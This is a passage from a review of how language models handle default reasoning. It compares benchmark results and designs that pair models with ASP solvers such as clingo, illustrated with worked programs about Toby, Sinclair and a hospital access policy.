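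Verification is harder than the scores suggest, since guessing already gives about 0.5, and GPT-4o scored barely above that. The models had particular trouble judging whether a set was complete. They rejected 41% of the correct answer sets and accepted 39% of the sets with one statement missing. Other alterations, such as reversing the negation of a statement, were easier to catch. A missing statement leaves no contradiction to notice, so the model has to work out what the program derives and compare the result with the proposed set.

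Every model did worst on computation, partly because an answer counts as correct only if the whole answer set matches exactly. An answer set in this task has 22 statements on average, and about 14 of them are facts given in the program, which leaves about eight to derive. A model that got each of the eight right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only about two-thirds of the time, which is close to o4-mini's score.

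Accuracy also depends on the program's structure. The models computed a correct answer set in 56.1% of cases for programs without any negation, compared with 19.4% for the rest. Scores were also much lower for programs with a loop through `not`, like the one in the professor program. The average score fell from 26% for programs with two answer sets to 21% for those with three. This roughly matches what the complexity results led us to expect, that long chains of rules are easier than defaults that block each other.

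A model could score perfectly on computation and still be unable to answer skeptical questions, because the task asks for only one answer set. The entailment problems don't require comparing answer sets, since each has only one. The reasoning models' high scores therefore apply to policies like the hospital's, but don't show how well the models handle unresolved conflicts, which Xiu and Liu test directly in their later benchmark.

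Two further results limit what we can conclude from the table. DeepSeek-R1's score on computation fell from 0.817 to 0.297 when the programs were in English. Ren and colleagues suggest that part of the general gap between code and English on this task comes from the difficulty of matching prose answers to a formal key. They also tested models on enlarged or renamed versions of 47 classic programs, including Sudoku and job scheduling. The average exact match was 8.6%, and the best model reached 26.4%. Those programs are mainly search problems with many constraints, so they are a better guide to the limits of direct solving in general than to its reliability on default rules.

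### Withdrawing a conclusion

A model faces an additional difficulty when an exception arrives after it has already given an answer. Suppose it has said that Ana may read Tom's record, and is then told that Tom has blocked access. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) automatically generate such conversations. Each begins with background rules and a question. New facts then arrive one by one, and after each one the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether the information so far supports the hypothesis.

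The benchmark has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions about things with invented names, so a model cannot answer from memory. For example, a conversation might include the statements that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. In the default reasoning problems, chains of five to twenty properties come with exceptions, irrelevant facts and disagreements between a more reliable and a less reliable expert. In the inheritance problems, a property passes down a hierarchy of classes until an exception blocks it.

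An algorithm computes the correct answer after every update. It traces the paths that support or block the conclusion and lets specific information override general information. If two conflicting paths are equally specific, the answer is unknown. The algorithm adapts a theory of inheritance that Horty, Thomason and Touretzky published in 1990, so the correct answers do not come from an ASP solver.

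To study revision, Sadhu and colleagues look at the moments when a model has just answered yes. They compare its accuracy when the next fact supports the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeats it. The difference between the two is their measure of confirmation bias. On default reasoning it varies enormously:

| Model | Supporting updates | Defeating updates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
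| GPT-5.1 | 0.970 | 0.035 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.871 | 0.203 | 0.668 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.008 |

(The gaps come from unrounded accuracies.)

GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer after only 3.5% of the defeating updates. A model that always repeated its initial "yes" would score 1 on supporting updates, where that answer remains correct, and 0 on defeating ones. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that a model weighs the evidence and discounts what contradicts its answer, as the term "confirmation bias" may suggest. Either behavior poses the same danger to users. GPT-5.1 would look excellent on a test in which most updates confirm the first answer.

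On the inheritance problems, GPT-5.1's accuracy on defeating updates rises to 0.712 and GPT-5-mini's to 0.997. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of updates in default reasoning. The instructions may also have contributed. The inheritance instructions specify the answer no if something explicitly blocks the property, while the default reasoning instructions offer yes, no or unknown without specifying which applies to a blocked default.

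That omission matters because formal systems treat it differently. Suppose professors normally teach, and J is a professor but an exception to the rule. The algorithm behind DERELAB treats the conclusion that J teaches as defeated, so the expected answer is no. In Reiter's logic, the exception only blocks the default, which leaves nothing to support either "J teaches" or "J does not teach". Xiu and colleagues would label the question undetermined. A model that changes its answer from yes to unknown has correctly withdrawn its conclusion, but gets no credit under DERELAB's expected answer.

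In default reasoning, a second question after each update asks whether the new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" for 95.4% of the defeating updates, but answered the main question correctly for only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the effect of the evidence but fails to revise its answer.

The 20.3% counts only correct answers, and GPT-5-mini may revise its answers much more often than that. Their other measurements suggest it does. When the correct answer changed between the start and end of a stretch of conversation, GPT-5-mini ended on its original, now incorrect answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B without extended thinking. If GPT-5-mini rarely keeps its first answer but is wrong after four defeating updates in five, it is probably moving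 from yes to unknown. Llama-3.1-70B shows a similar mismatch, with 85.1% on the second question and 14.9% on the first, and Sadhu and colleagues note that it answers "unknown" very often. Counting the "unknown" answers among GPT-5-mini's errors would show whether it does the same.

The missing instruction cannot fully explain the results, because Gemma-4-31B received the same prompt and matched the expected answer after 90.7% of the defeating updates. GPT-5.1 often kept its first answer, which also points to a real failure to revise.

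The order of the two questions also mattered. A model that has just answered no can easily add that the evidence weakened the hypothesis, so Sadhu and colleagues asked six of the models about the effect first. Accuracy in recognising a defeating update as weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3-32B. The gap between supporting and defeating updates stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the others, including one Gemma model that went from no gap to one of 0.259. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B with extended thinking were not tested in this order, so their results might also depend on it.

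Some models instead revise too readily. In the easier branching hierarchies, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-5.1. In the hospital example, a model that revises too readily might revoke Ana's access to Tom's record because another patient had blocked his own, while a model that revises too little might leave her access in place after Tom blocked it.

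### Whether writing out the steps helps

The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same model without and with extended thinking. Thinking raised its accuracy on defeating updates from 0.307 to 0.873 but lowered it by about ten points on supporting updates. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on programs in code. Thinking raised its score from 0.890 to 0.967 on entailment and from 0.065 to 0.244 on computation, but hardly changed its score on verification. They also found that, among models of comparable size, longer reasoning was associated with better scores.

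Kirkpatrick and Sterken seem to have found that accuracy fell with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to explain its reasoning step by step before it answers. The average drop was 11.14 percentage points, counting only the 18 models that had scored above 75% with one-word answers. Fourteen of these models did worse and four did better.

| Model | One-word answer | Change with chain of thought |
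|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | −18.8 |
| Yi Chat 34B | 85.9% | −33.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 79.9% | −41.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |

Three older open models, Yi and the two Llama 2 models, account for more than half of the total decline. Without them, the average drop is about 5.6 points. The ten models below the 75% threshold gained about nine points on average, mostly because two Code Llama models started from very low scores.

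The scores may overstate the harm because of the answer key. The two Llama 2 models had scored almost exactly what a model would get by always answering yes. If they were nearly always answering yes, any prompt that made them say no more often would have lowered their scores, even if their reasoning had not become worse.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read through three models' wrong answers to find out what had caused the errors. Sometimes a model treated a generic as a universal rule, required a deductive proof, or rejected a default for lack of statistics. In other cases, it reasoned sensibly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. In one example, hummingbirds drink nectar but one called Frank does not, and the question is about another, Henry, who is quick. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar and that his quickness is irrelevant. But it misunderstood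 the question, rejected the inference because it was defeasible, and answered no.

This kind of mistake explains much of the conflict. The inferences in that study are short and need little working out, so a longer answer mainly gives the model more room to overanalyze what "defeasibly infer" means. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. The May 2024 version gained 16.3 points when the prompt included solved examples, almost as much as it gained from chain of thought. It may have had more trouble understanding the question than reasoning about it.

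The problems in the other two benchmarks require more work. A model may have to follow a chain of seven rules in ASPBench, or keep track of a conclusion through a long series of updates in DERELAB. Writing out its steps lets it record what it has established. Sadhu and colleagues also told every model to output only the answer word, so a model without a thinking mode could not write out any steps.

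The models differ as well. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested no reasoning models and left OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to future work. Asking an ordinary chat model to explain itself differs from using a model trained to reason at length before answering. Since the models, the questions and the type of reasoning all changed between these studies, we cannot tell how much each contributed. One could find out by giving the hummingbird questions to Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and the Zibber questions to an ordinary model with a chain-of-thought prompt.

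The age of the models is another reason for caution. The newest models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study date from 2024, and the newest in ASPBench, which include o4-mini and two Qwen3 models, date from 2025. DERELAB, published in August 2026, includes Google's Gemma 4 models from that year, but the largest of these has 31 billion parameters. Its only configurations with explicit reasoning were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B. The best *d* on stated rules with a single answer set, about 0.98, comes from o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

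## How language models and solvers are combined

A model that works alone, as in the tests above, has to both read the rules and draw the conclusions. Researchers have divided this work in three ways. In NL2ASP and LLM+ASP, the model writes a program and clingo draws the conclusions. In MultiLogicNMRer, the model carries out a solver's algorithm on English sentences. In LOGicalThought, the model writes a program and receives what a solver derives from it, but produces the final answer itself.

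A two-rule problem from the prompts of Xiu and Liu is enough to show the differences. Toby is handsome and not noisy, and two defaults apply to him:

- If someone is handsome then he is delicious, unless he is not drab.
- If someone is not noisy then he is not drab, unless he is delicious.

The adjectives are arbitrary. Each rule's conclusion is the exception to the other rule, so there are two extensions, as with the professor who is also the chair. Toby is delicious in one extension and not drab in the other, so "Toby is not drab" is Unknown in the skeptical mode and True in the credulous mode.

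### One-shot translation

NL2ASP, which Xiu and Liu use as a baseline, asks the model for an ASP program once and passes it to clingo. A correct program for Toby is:

```
handsome(toby).
-noisy(toby).
delicious(X) :- handsome(X), not -drab(X).
-drab(X)     :- -noisy(X), not delicious(X).
```

The phrase "unless he is not drab" needs both kinds of negation, so it is written as `not -drab(X)`. Clingo returns the two answer sets, and the label depends only on which of them contain `-drab(toby)`.

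If the model leaves out one minus sign and writes `not drab(X)` in the first rule, that rule always applies, because nothing in the program can derive `drab(toby)`. Its conclusion then blocks the other rule, so Clingo returns a single answer set, in which Toby is delicious. The skeptical label for "Toby is delicious" changes from Unknown to True, and the credulous label for "Toby is not drab" changes from True to Unknown. The skeptical label for "Toby is not drab" happens to stay correct.

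NL2ASP does not compare the program with the text, so this error carries over uncorrected into the answer. A one-shot design also gives the model no chance to use clingo's error message when clingo rejects a program.

Some earlier systems left less of the translation to the machine by accepting only controlled natural language, a restricted English with a formally defined grammar. According to *ASP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating English into ASP (distinct from Ren and colleagues' ASPBench), this restriction ensured a reliable translation. A hospital using such a system would have had to rewrite its policy in the restricted English first.

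Language models removed that requirement, but the first systems still needed a lot of preparation. Ishay and Lee describe two systems from 2023 that they built with Zhun Yang. In one, the model wrote only part of the program. People wrote the rest as modules of background knowledge and also supplied solved examples for each class of problem. In the other, the model wrote complete programs, but the prompts were specific to logic grid puzzles, the only problems they tested it on. Neither system let the model correct a faulty program.

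### Translation with self-correction

LLM+ASP, the newer system of Ishay and Lee, adds that chance to correct mistakes. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives the problem, general instructions and, optionally, a guide to ASP. It writes a complete program.
2. Clingo runs the program.
3. The model receives the problem again, together with its program and clingo's output. It chooses UPDATE and writes a complete new program, or it chooses PASS and accepts the result.
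4. After an UPDATE, clingo runs the new program and the model chooses again, up to a limit of ten revisions. After a PASS, another model call puts clingo's output into readable English.

The instructions are the same for every kind of task and include no solved examples or hand-written knowledge. They tell the model to choose PASS only if it is absolutely sure, and to have clingo display intermediate results so that there is more to check than the final answer.

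Ishay and Lee print one full run, on a puzzle about six houses with one occupant each. The model's first program assigned every nationality, occupation and house type to exactly one house, but did not limit each house to one nationality, one occupation and one type. In clingo's first solution, house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin at once, and the lawyer in house 1 was also an architect. The model chose UPDATE and added the missing rules. Clingo then found the correct solution, and the model chose PASS.

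That mistake was easy to notice because the output was absurd. For Toby, however, the program without the minus sign returns `delicious(toby)`, which looks reasonable and belongs to a real extension. To detect the error, the model has to notice that a second answer set is missing, either by checking its program against the text or by working out the other extension itself, which the solver was supposed to do. The model that misread the rule is also the only check on the result, and even the most reliable model that Ishay and Lee tested was wrong in about one in twenty of its approvals.

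How the system calls clingo also matters for defaults. In the puzzle run, clingo stopped after one answer set, which is enough for a puzzle with one solution. To answer a skeptical question, clingo must find all the answer sets or use an added constraint to search for a counterexample. If it stops after the first answer set for Toby, the label can be wrong even when the program is correct.

### The reference guide

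Models have seen less ASP than Python, and they often make the same few mistakes when writing ASP. Ishay and Lee therefore put a guide to the language in the prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro condense the official clingo manual to about 22,000 tokens, then produced a basic version of about 2,600 tokens from that.

The short guide worked better than the long one. On the largest logic puzzles, the four reasoning models made a total of 84 syntax errors without a guide, about 40 with the long guide and 16 with the short one. The number of programs that left out a constraint of the puzzle rose from 46 without a guide to 66 with the long guide, but fell to 32 with the short one. Ishay and Lee call the long guide's effect "context rot", meaning that a long prompt makes it harder for a model to attend to every detail of the problem.

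The short guide covers facts, rules, constraints, arithmetic, optimisation and planning, but contains very little about defaults. Its examples use `not` without explaining default negation, and it lists the minus sign only as an arithmetic operator. A model has to know already what `not -drab(X)` means. One rule in the planning example is a default, which keeps a block in place unless someone moves it:

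```
holds(on(X,Z),t) :- holds(on(X,Z),t-1), not moved(X,t).
```

The guide did not help on Xiu and Liu's default problems. Average accuracy on skeptical questions was 92.9% without it and 90.5% with it, a small difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the guide helps therefore comes mainly from puzzles and planning.

### Other kinds of feedback

The loop depends on what the model can learn from a failed attempt. When a program has no answer set, clingo's output gives the model little information about the cause, so Ishay and Lee suggest adding tools that find the conflicting rules.

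The agent in *ASP-Bench* uses clingo's error messages and failed test cases to repair its programs. Tests written by someone other than the model check the program independently of the model's own reading. For the hospital policy, a test with both a block and an emergency would expose a program that lacks the emergency clause.

A theorem prover can give more specific feedback. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), a model translates a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation into formal logic, and the prover Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the hypothesis. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, at most three times. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a life-saving treatment but is too confused to make a competent decision. The failed step showed that nothing connected the patient's lack of competence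 to the duty to treat.

A loop that succeeds only when it finds a proof suits the task of completing an explanation. It would be risky for questions about defaults, where the correct answer may be Unknown, because it favors adding premises until a proof exists.

### The model inside a solver's algorithm

Xiu and Liu propose MultiLogicNMRer, a system that keeps the facts and rules in English. A language model performs each step of an algorithm that is part of clingo's core strategy.

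The algorithm does not try every combination of defaults. It keeps two sets of statements for the extension it is looking for. The lower bound contains what must be in the extension, and the upper bound contains everything that could still be in it. At the start, the lower bound holds the given facts and the upper bound holds every statement that appears in the facts and rules. The algorithm then brings the two together:

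1. **Raise the lower bound.** Delete every rule whose exception is in the upper bound, and drop the "unless" part from the other rules. Their exceptions are no longer possible, so whatever they yield is certain. Add it to the lower bound.
2. **Reduce the upper bound.** Go back to the original rules and delete only those whose exception is in the lower bound. The others might still apply. Remove from the upper bound anything that they cannot yield.
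3. **Repeat** both steps until nothing changes.
4. **Compare the bounds.** If the lower bound contains a statement that the upper bound lacks, this part of the search has no extension. If the bounds are equal, they are an extension. Otherwise, pick a statement that is only in the upper bound and continue in two branches, one that adds it to the lower bound and one that removes it from the upper bound.

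For Toby, both bounds always contain the two facts, so the table shows only the other statements.

| Point in the search | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | delicious, not drab |
| After the first round | none | delicious, not drab |
| Branch that adds "delicious" | delicious | delicious, not drab |
| The same branch, refined | delicious | delicious |
| Branch that removes "delicious" | none | not drab |
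| The same branch, refined | not drab | not drab |

The first round changes nothing because both exceptions are possible but neither is certain. No conclusion can be confirmed or ruled out, so the search has to branch.

If "delicious" is in the lower bound, the exception to the second rule certainly holds, so the rule does not apply. The upper bound then no longer contains "not drab", and both bounds equal the extension in which Toby is delicious. If "delicious" is not in the upper bound, the exception cannot hold, so the second rule yields "not drab" and both bounds equal the other extension.

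MultiLogicNMRer divides this procedure into six modules:

- **Grounding** replaces "someone" with a name, as in "If Toby is handsome then Toby is delicious, unless Toby is not drab."
- **Bound initialization** collects the statements for the starting bounds.
- **Reduction** splits each rule into its condition, conclusion and exception, and decides whether the rule survives.
- **Reasoning** applies the surviving rules one at a time until they yield nothing new.
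- **Selection** picks the statement on which to branch.
- **Label generation** reads the finished extensions and answers True, False or Unknown in the requested mode.

A prompted language model runs every module except selection, which compares numerical representations of the sentences.

### Errors, ablation and cost

Semantic errors can still occur when the rules are kept in English. Xiu and Liu show several that occurred after a language model rewrote the template sentences in more varied English. One rule says that courageous people are not likely to feel isolated, "except when they are unknown or feel relieved". The grounding module turned the exceptions into conditions, so that the rule applied to Sinclair only if he was not unknown and did not feel relieved. As in the penicillin example, the rule now requires proof that there is no exception. In another case, the reduction module kept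 a rule even though its exception was among the facts.

The reasoning module also failed to connect a fact about someone who "exhibits an essence of purity" with a rule about someone who "embodies purity". An ASP program has the same difficulty if the translator gives the two phrases different predicates. In the reasoning module, the model tries again to match the phrases each time it applies the rule, and may succeed or fail each time.

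To find out which parts of the system matter, Xiu and Liu tested four reduced versions on skeptical questions. Accuracy dropped clearly when they removed grounding, reduction or both, and substantially when a single model call applied all the surviving rules together. They explain this last result by saying that applying one rule is easier for a model than working through ten.

The ablation supports working in small steps, but it doesn't show that a language model should perform them. Once the reduction module has split a rule into condition, conclusion and exception, it has extracted everything an ASP rule contains, so ordinary code could run the rest of the algorithm. Testing such a version would show how much of the benefit comes from reading one rule at a time and how much from having the model do the inference.

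Xiu and Liu tried giving a model the whole algorithm in one prompt, but that is a weak test of whether it could run the search alone. The model is told to give the label without writing out any reasoning. The version with solved examples uses Toby's problem and contains a mistake in the branching. One step both adds "delicious" to the lower bound and removes it from the upper bound, which under the algorithm means that no extension exists.

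MultiLogicNMRer needs 100 to 200 model calls for each problem, which has about ten rules and three questions. Xiu and Liu acknowledge that this limits its practical use. LLM+ASP averaged 2.18 revisions across all its benchmarks, or about five calls per problem when the first program, the final PASS and the formatting step are included.

Making so many calls also raises the chance of an error. If each call were independently right 99% of the time, only 13% to 37% of runs would contain no error. The measured accuracy on skeptical questions was much higher, between 64.5% and 82.0% on the main dataset, so either the individual steps are very reliable or many errors don't change the final answer.

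Some errors are harmless because the algorithm repeats its checks. Suppose the model fails to delete the second rule in the branch that assumes "delicious". "Not drab" then stays in the upper bound, and the search branches again. If the model makes no further mistake, one of the new branches fails and the other reaches the correct extension, so the error adds extra calls but does not change the answer. A misreading that recurs every time the model reads the same sentence is more dangerous, because no later round corrects it.

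### The program as context for the model

LOGicalThought uses a translated program and has the model give the final answer. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed it for long documents such as tax laws, contracts and clinical trial reports. Given a set of guidelines and a scenario, the system must decide whether together they entail a hypothesis, contradict it or do neither.

In their illustration, Alice paid Bob $2,325 in cash during 2018 for walking her dog. The hypothesis is that a section of US tax law applies to this money unless she paid in cryptocurrency. The model first selects the relevant provisions and builds what they call the symbolic graph context, which has three parts:

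- an outline of the selected rules and their relations, including which rule overrides which;
- facts in the form of triples, such as "Alice, paid in cash, 2325";
- the questions that need answers, such as whether Alice paid Bob in cryptocurrency.

The model then translates this material into a program for ErgoAI, a reasoning system in which some rules can override others. A script repairs common syntax errors, and ErgoAI compiles the program. The system discards any facts and rules that fail to compile and runs the questions against the rest. The remaining program and ErgoAI's answers form the logic-based context.

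Finally, the model receives both contexts and the hypothesis, and chooses the label. It can overrule a correct result from ErgoAI, but it can also correct a result when the program has missed something. For example, if one of the triples recorded that the hospital had suspended Ana, the model could refuse her access even though no rule mentioned suspension.

Discarding rules is especially risky with defaults, because losing a rule from a non-monotonic program can add conclusions as well as remove them, whereas in a monotonic logic it can only remove them. If the hospital's rule about blocked records failed to compile, the remaining program would give Ana access to Tom's record even after he had blocked it. The graph context might still contain the block, and the model might detect the conflict. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarding rules can lose important information, so they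 include the whole surviving program alongside the answers.

The two contexts seem to work best together. Averaging the accuracies that Nananukul and colleagues list for six models on four benchmarks gives 69.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, 69.4% with the graph context alone, 70.4% with the logic-based context alone and 73.8% with both. No variant uses ErgoAI's answer as the label, so we cannot tell whether the model's final decision corrects more of ErgoAI's mistakes than it introduces.

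There is some evidence that the final step, choosing a label, can fail even when the reasoning is sound. Nananukul and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning in cases where LOGicalThought and chain-of-thought prompting gave different labels. The label was wrong despite reasoning that the grader judged correct in 28% of these cases for LOGicalThought and 41% for chain-of-thought prompting, though the grader may also have made mistakes.

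### What remains guaranteed

| Design | Who translates | Who infers | Who checks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2ASP | the model, once | clingo | no one | exact inference from the program |
| LLM+ASP | the model, with up to ten revisions | clingo | the same model | exact inference from the program |
| MultiLogicNMRer | the model, which splits up English rules | the model, one rule at a time | no one checks the individual steps | none |
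| LOGicalThought | the model, through a graph and a program | ErgoAI, then the model | a script and the compiler, for syntax only | none for the final label |

The guarantee changes what a person has to check. In Toby's case, someone who knows ASP can compare four lines of code with four English sentences. If the code matches the sentences, clingo's two answer sets are correct and no one has to repeat the search. To check MultiLogicNMRer, a person has to go through the model's work in every call. With LOGicalThought, a person could confirm every line of the program and still not know which label the model will choose.

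Clingo's guarantee covers only its own output. In LLM+ASP, a language model then translates that output into English and could omit or misstate a fact. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ana may read a record, a few lines of ordinary code could avoid this risk by checking the answer sets for `may_read(ana,tom)`.

*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system that also uses a model to explain results, but with more safeguards. A symbolic engine works out which arguments stand, and a language model answers questions about them and turns plain English into candidate formal statements. The server checks every quotation in an answer against the source text before the user sees it. If the check fails, the model gets one more attempt, and after a second failure the user sees only a short notice.

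A model must also pass repeated tests before the system will use it. It must propose the expected formal change in every case, and any report it makes on whether an argument stands must match the engine's result. The tests cover the system's built-in scenarios, so a model that passes them can still misread a rule that a user writes later.

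## Results when both methods face the same problems

Clingo's guarantee is of little use if the model writes the wrong program, so the case for a solver depends on measured scores. Two studies gave the same models the same default rules with and without a solver. Xiu and Liu found that the solver helped some models and hurt others, with little difference on average. Ishay and Lee found average gains of about 30 points on the same benchmark, but none on a second benchmark, where the text states which rule outranks which.

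### The two benchmarks

The first benchmark is MultiLogicNMR, which Xiu and Liu generated from random default theories. A typical problem has 12 facts about one person, 10 rules and three questions. The test set has 500 problems for each reasoning mode, split equally among theories with one, two, three, four and five extensions. The labels True, False and Unknown are about equally common.

One of the problems is about Sinclair, who is pure, calm and not scared, among other things. The rule "If someoneA is pure then he is financial, unless he is actual" always applies to him, because nothing in the problem can show that he is actual. "Sinclair is not financial" is therefore False. The answer to another question, whether Sinclair is not sorry, depends on three rules that block one another:

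```
-sorry(X)    :- -confused(X), -pessimistic(X),
                not -inexpensive(X), not -relieved(X).
-relieved(X) :- -super(X), -pessimistic(X),
                not -lonely(X), not -sorry(X).
-lonely(X)   :- -scared(X), not -known(X), not -relieved(X).
```

The facts satisfy every condition without a `not`, and no rule can yield "not known" or "not inexpensive" for Sinclair. If an extension contains "not relieved", the first and third rules are blocked and the second yields "not relieved". If an extension lacks "not relieved", the first and third rules yield "not sorry" and "not lonely", which block the second. There are therefore two extensions, and "Sinclair is not sorry" holds in only one of them, so its skeptical label is Unknown.

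The second benchmark comes from Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*. Its problems describe animals playing a board game, with rules that can contradict each other and a list of which rule takes priority. In one example, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Rule 1 makes the frog build a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the other two combined. According to rule 2, anyone who attacks the cat's fields does not build there, and rule 2 has priority. In ASP, the weaker rule gets an exception and the stronger one does not:

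```
-builds(X)   :- attacks(X).
builds(frog) :- money(frog,F), money(lion,L), money(dog,D),
                F > L+D, not -builds(frog).
```

Nothing shows that the frog attacks the fields, so rule 2 does not apply and the frog builds. Because rule 2 has priority, a reader has to check it before reaching that answer. If rule 1 had priority instead, the reader could ignore rule 2. Kazemi and colleagues include both types of conflict. The stated priorities settle every conflict, so there is only one acceptable set of conclusions, and skeptical and credulous answers are the same. The three labels are proved, disproved and unknown.

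BoardgameQA also leaves out some of the knowledge its problems require. One fact may be that the dog is a nurse, while the rule applies to dogs that work in healthcare. Kazemi and colleagues did this partly because systems that translate text for a solver might excel on fully stated problems but do worse in real applications.

### One translation and no second attempt

Xiu and Liu compared direct answers with NL2ASP, which translates once and never revises. The direct answers below come from a few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples. Each cell gives percent accuracy on skeptical questions, then on credulous ones.

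| Model | Few-shot | NL2ASP | MultiLogicNMRer | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 51.9 / 67.6 | 71.3 / 69.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6 / 52.6 | 64.3 / 59.7 | 74.9 / 82.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.4 / 42.7 | 38.8 / 37.5 | 64.5 / 65.1 | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 53.6 / 60.6 | 38.7 / 48.0 | 82.0 / 82.8 | 70.1 / 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 43.1 / 57.5 | 37.8 / 45.1 | 75.3 / 80.7 | 76.5 / 79.8 |

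Clingo helped the first two models and hurt the other three. On skeptical questions, NL2ASP averaged 50.2% across all five models, compared with 48.9% for the few-shot prompt. On credulous questions, it averaged 51.9%, compared with 56.2%. Some individual models changed much more than the averages did. On skeptical questions, o3-mini gained 19 points and Gemma3-27B lost 15.

The difference between models must come from their programs, since clingo runs every model's code the same way. A faithful program always gives the right label, so the share of faithful programs cannot exceed the accuracy. For Gemma3-27B, that share is at most 39% on skeptical questions. If its unfaithful programs gave the right label a third of the time by chance, the share would be about 8%. Under the same assumption, it would be about 57% for o3-mini. That is a modest success rate for sentences that follow a few fixed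 templates, but o3-mini still did better with the solver than when it answered directly.

MultiLogicNMRer, in which the model carries out the solver's algorithm on the English sentences, scored higher than both methods with every model Xiu and Liu tried it on. They also briefly fine-tuned the two open models on problems from the same generator. The fine-tuned models scored close to MultiLogicNMRer, except that Gemma3-27B was 12 points behind on skeptical questions.

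Three computer science students who knew the theory of extensions answered questions on 50 problems in each mode. Their average accuracy was 89.3% on skeptical questions and 95.4% on credulous ones.

### Longer problems with more extensions

Xiu and Liu also made a harder test set with 6, 8, 10, 12 or 16 extensions per problem. The extra extensions should not be a problem for clingo at this size. But these problems have about twice as many facts and rules, so the translator has about twice as many chances to make a mistake.

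With o3-mini, NL2ASP's score fell from 71.3% to 52.3% on skeptical questions and from 69.3% to 50.3% on credulous ones. Direct reasoning with the few-shot prompt hardly changed, scoring 47.3% and 67.9%, so it was now more than 17 points ahead on credulous questions.

By a rough calculation, length alone could explain this. If o3-mini translates 57% of the shorter problems faithfully and errors occur independently in each sentence, doubling the length would leave 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32%, of the programs faithful. If a third of the rest still gave the right answer by luck, accuracy would be 55%, close to the measured 52.3%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell less than this calculation predicts, from 64.3% to 57.7%.

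NL2ASP scored about 28% on skeptical questions with DeepSeek-R1-32B and Gemma3-27B, below the 33% expected from guessing. This suggests many programs produced no usable answer and were counted as wrong.

The fine-tuned models also scored lower on the longer problems than on the shorter ones, with DeepSeek-R1-32B dropping from 76.5% to 63.0% on skeptical questions. MultiLogicNMRer's scores changed much less, falling from 82.0% to 80.7% with Gemma3-27B and rising from 74.9% to 79.8% with GPT-4o-mini. It handles one rule at a time, so a longer problem requires more calls but doesn't make each call harder.

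Xiu and Liu then ran MultiLogicNMRer on 100 problems from the older LogicNMR benchmark, where every theory has a single extension. GPT-4o-mini scored 27.3% with a plain prompt, 31.9% with a few-shot prompt and 74.3% with MultiLogicNMRer. The improvement cannot come from keeping track of several extensions, because each theory had only one. On another dataset, GPT-4o-mini with MultiLogicNMRer scored 36.2% on one-step problems, below the few-shot prompt's 46.8%, but 95.0% on five-step problems, where the few-shot prompt scored 35.0%. They did not report NL2ASP on either dataset, so these results don't show how clingo would have done.

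### Translation with revisions

Ishay and Lee tested stronger models in November and December 2025, on 200 problems for each mode of MultiLogicNMR and 200 from BoardgameQA. Each cell shows accuracy averaged over three runs, first for direct reasoning and then for LLM+ASP, their pipeline with revisions.

| Model | Skeptical | Credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 93.8 | 89.8 → 96.3 |
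| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3 → 98.3 | 36.2 → 98.3 | 93.0 → 94.7 |
| o4-mini | 67.5 → 95.8 | 69.7 → 84.0 | 88.2 → 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 39.3 → 83.8 | 46.8 → 73.5 | 81.0 → 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.7 → 74.3 | 51.0 → 55.3 | 71.3 → 44.0 |
| Average | 59.0 → 90.5 | 52.9 → 81.0 | 84.7 → 82.4 |

On MultiLogicNMR, every model gained in both modes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every skeptical question correctly in all three runs. Results on BoardgameQA were mixed. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five that is not a reasoning model, lost 27 points, which pulled the five-model average below that of direct reasoning. The four reasoning models together rose from 88.0% to 92.0%, although o4-mini lost three points.

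Ishay and Lee attribute the contrast to task structure. A model can follow the priorities in BoardgameQA as a fixed procedure, whereas MultiLogicNMR requires it to consider several possible worlds. This agrees with the complexity results, where the argument for using a solver was strongest when defaults conflict and no priorities rank them.

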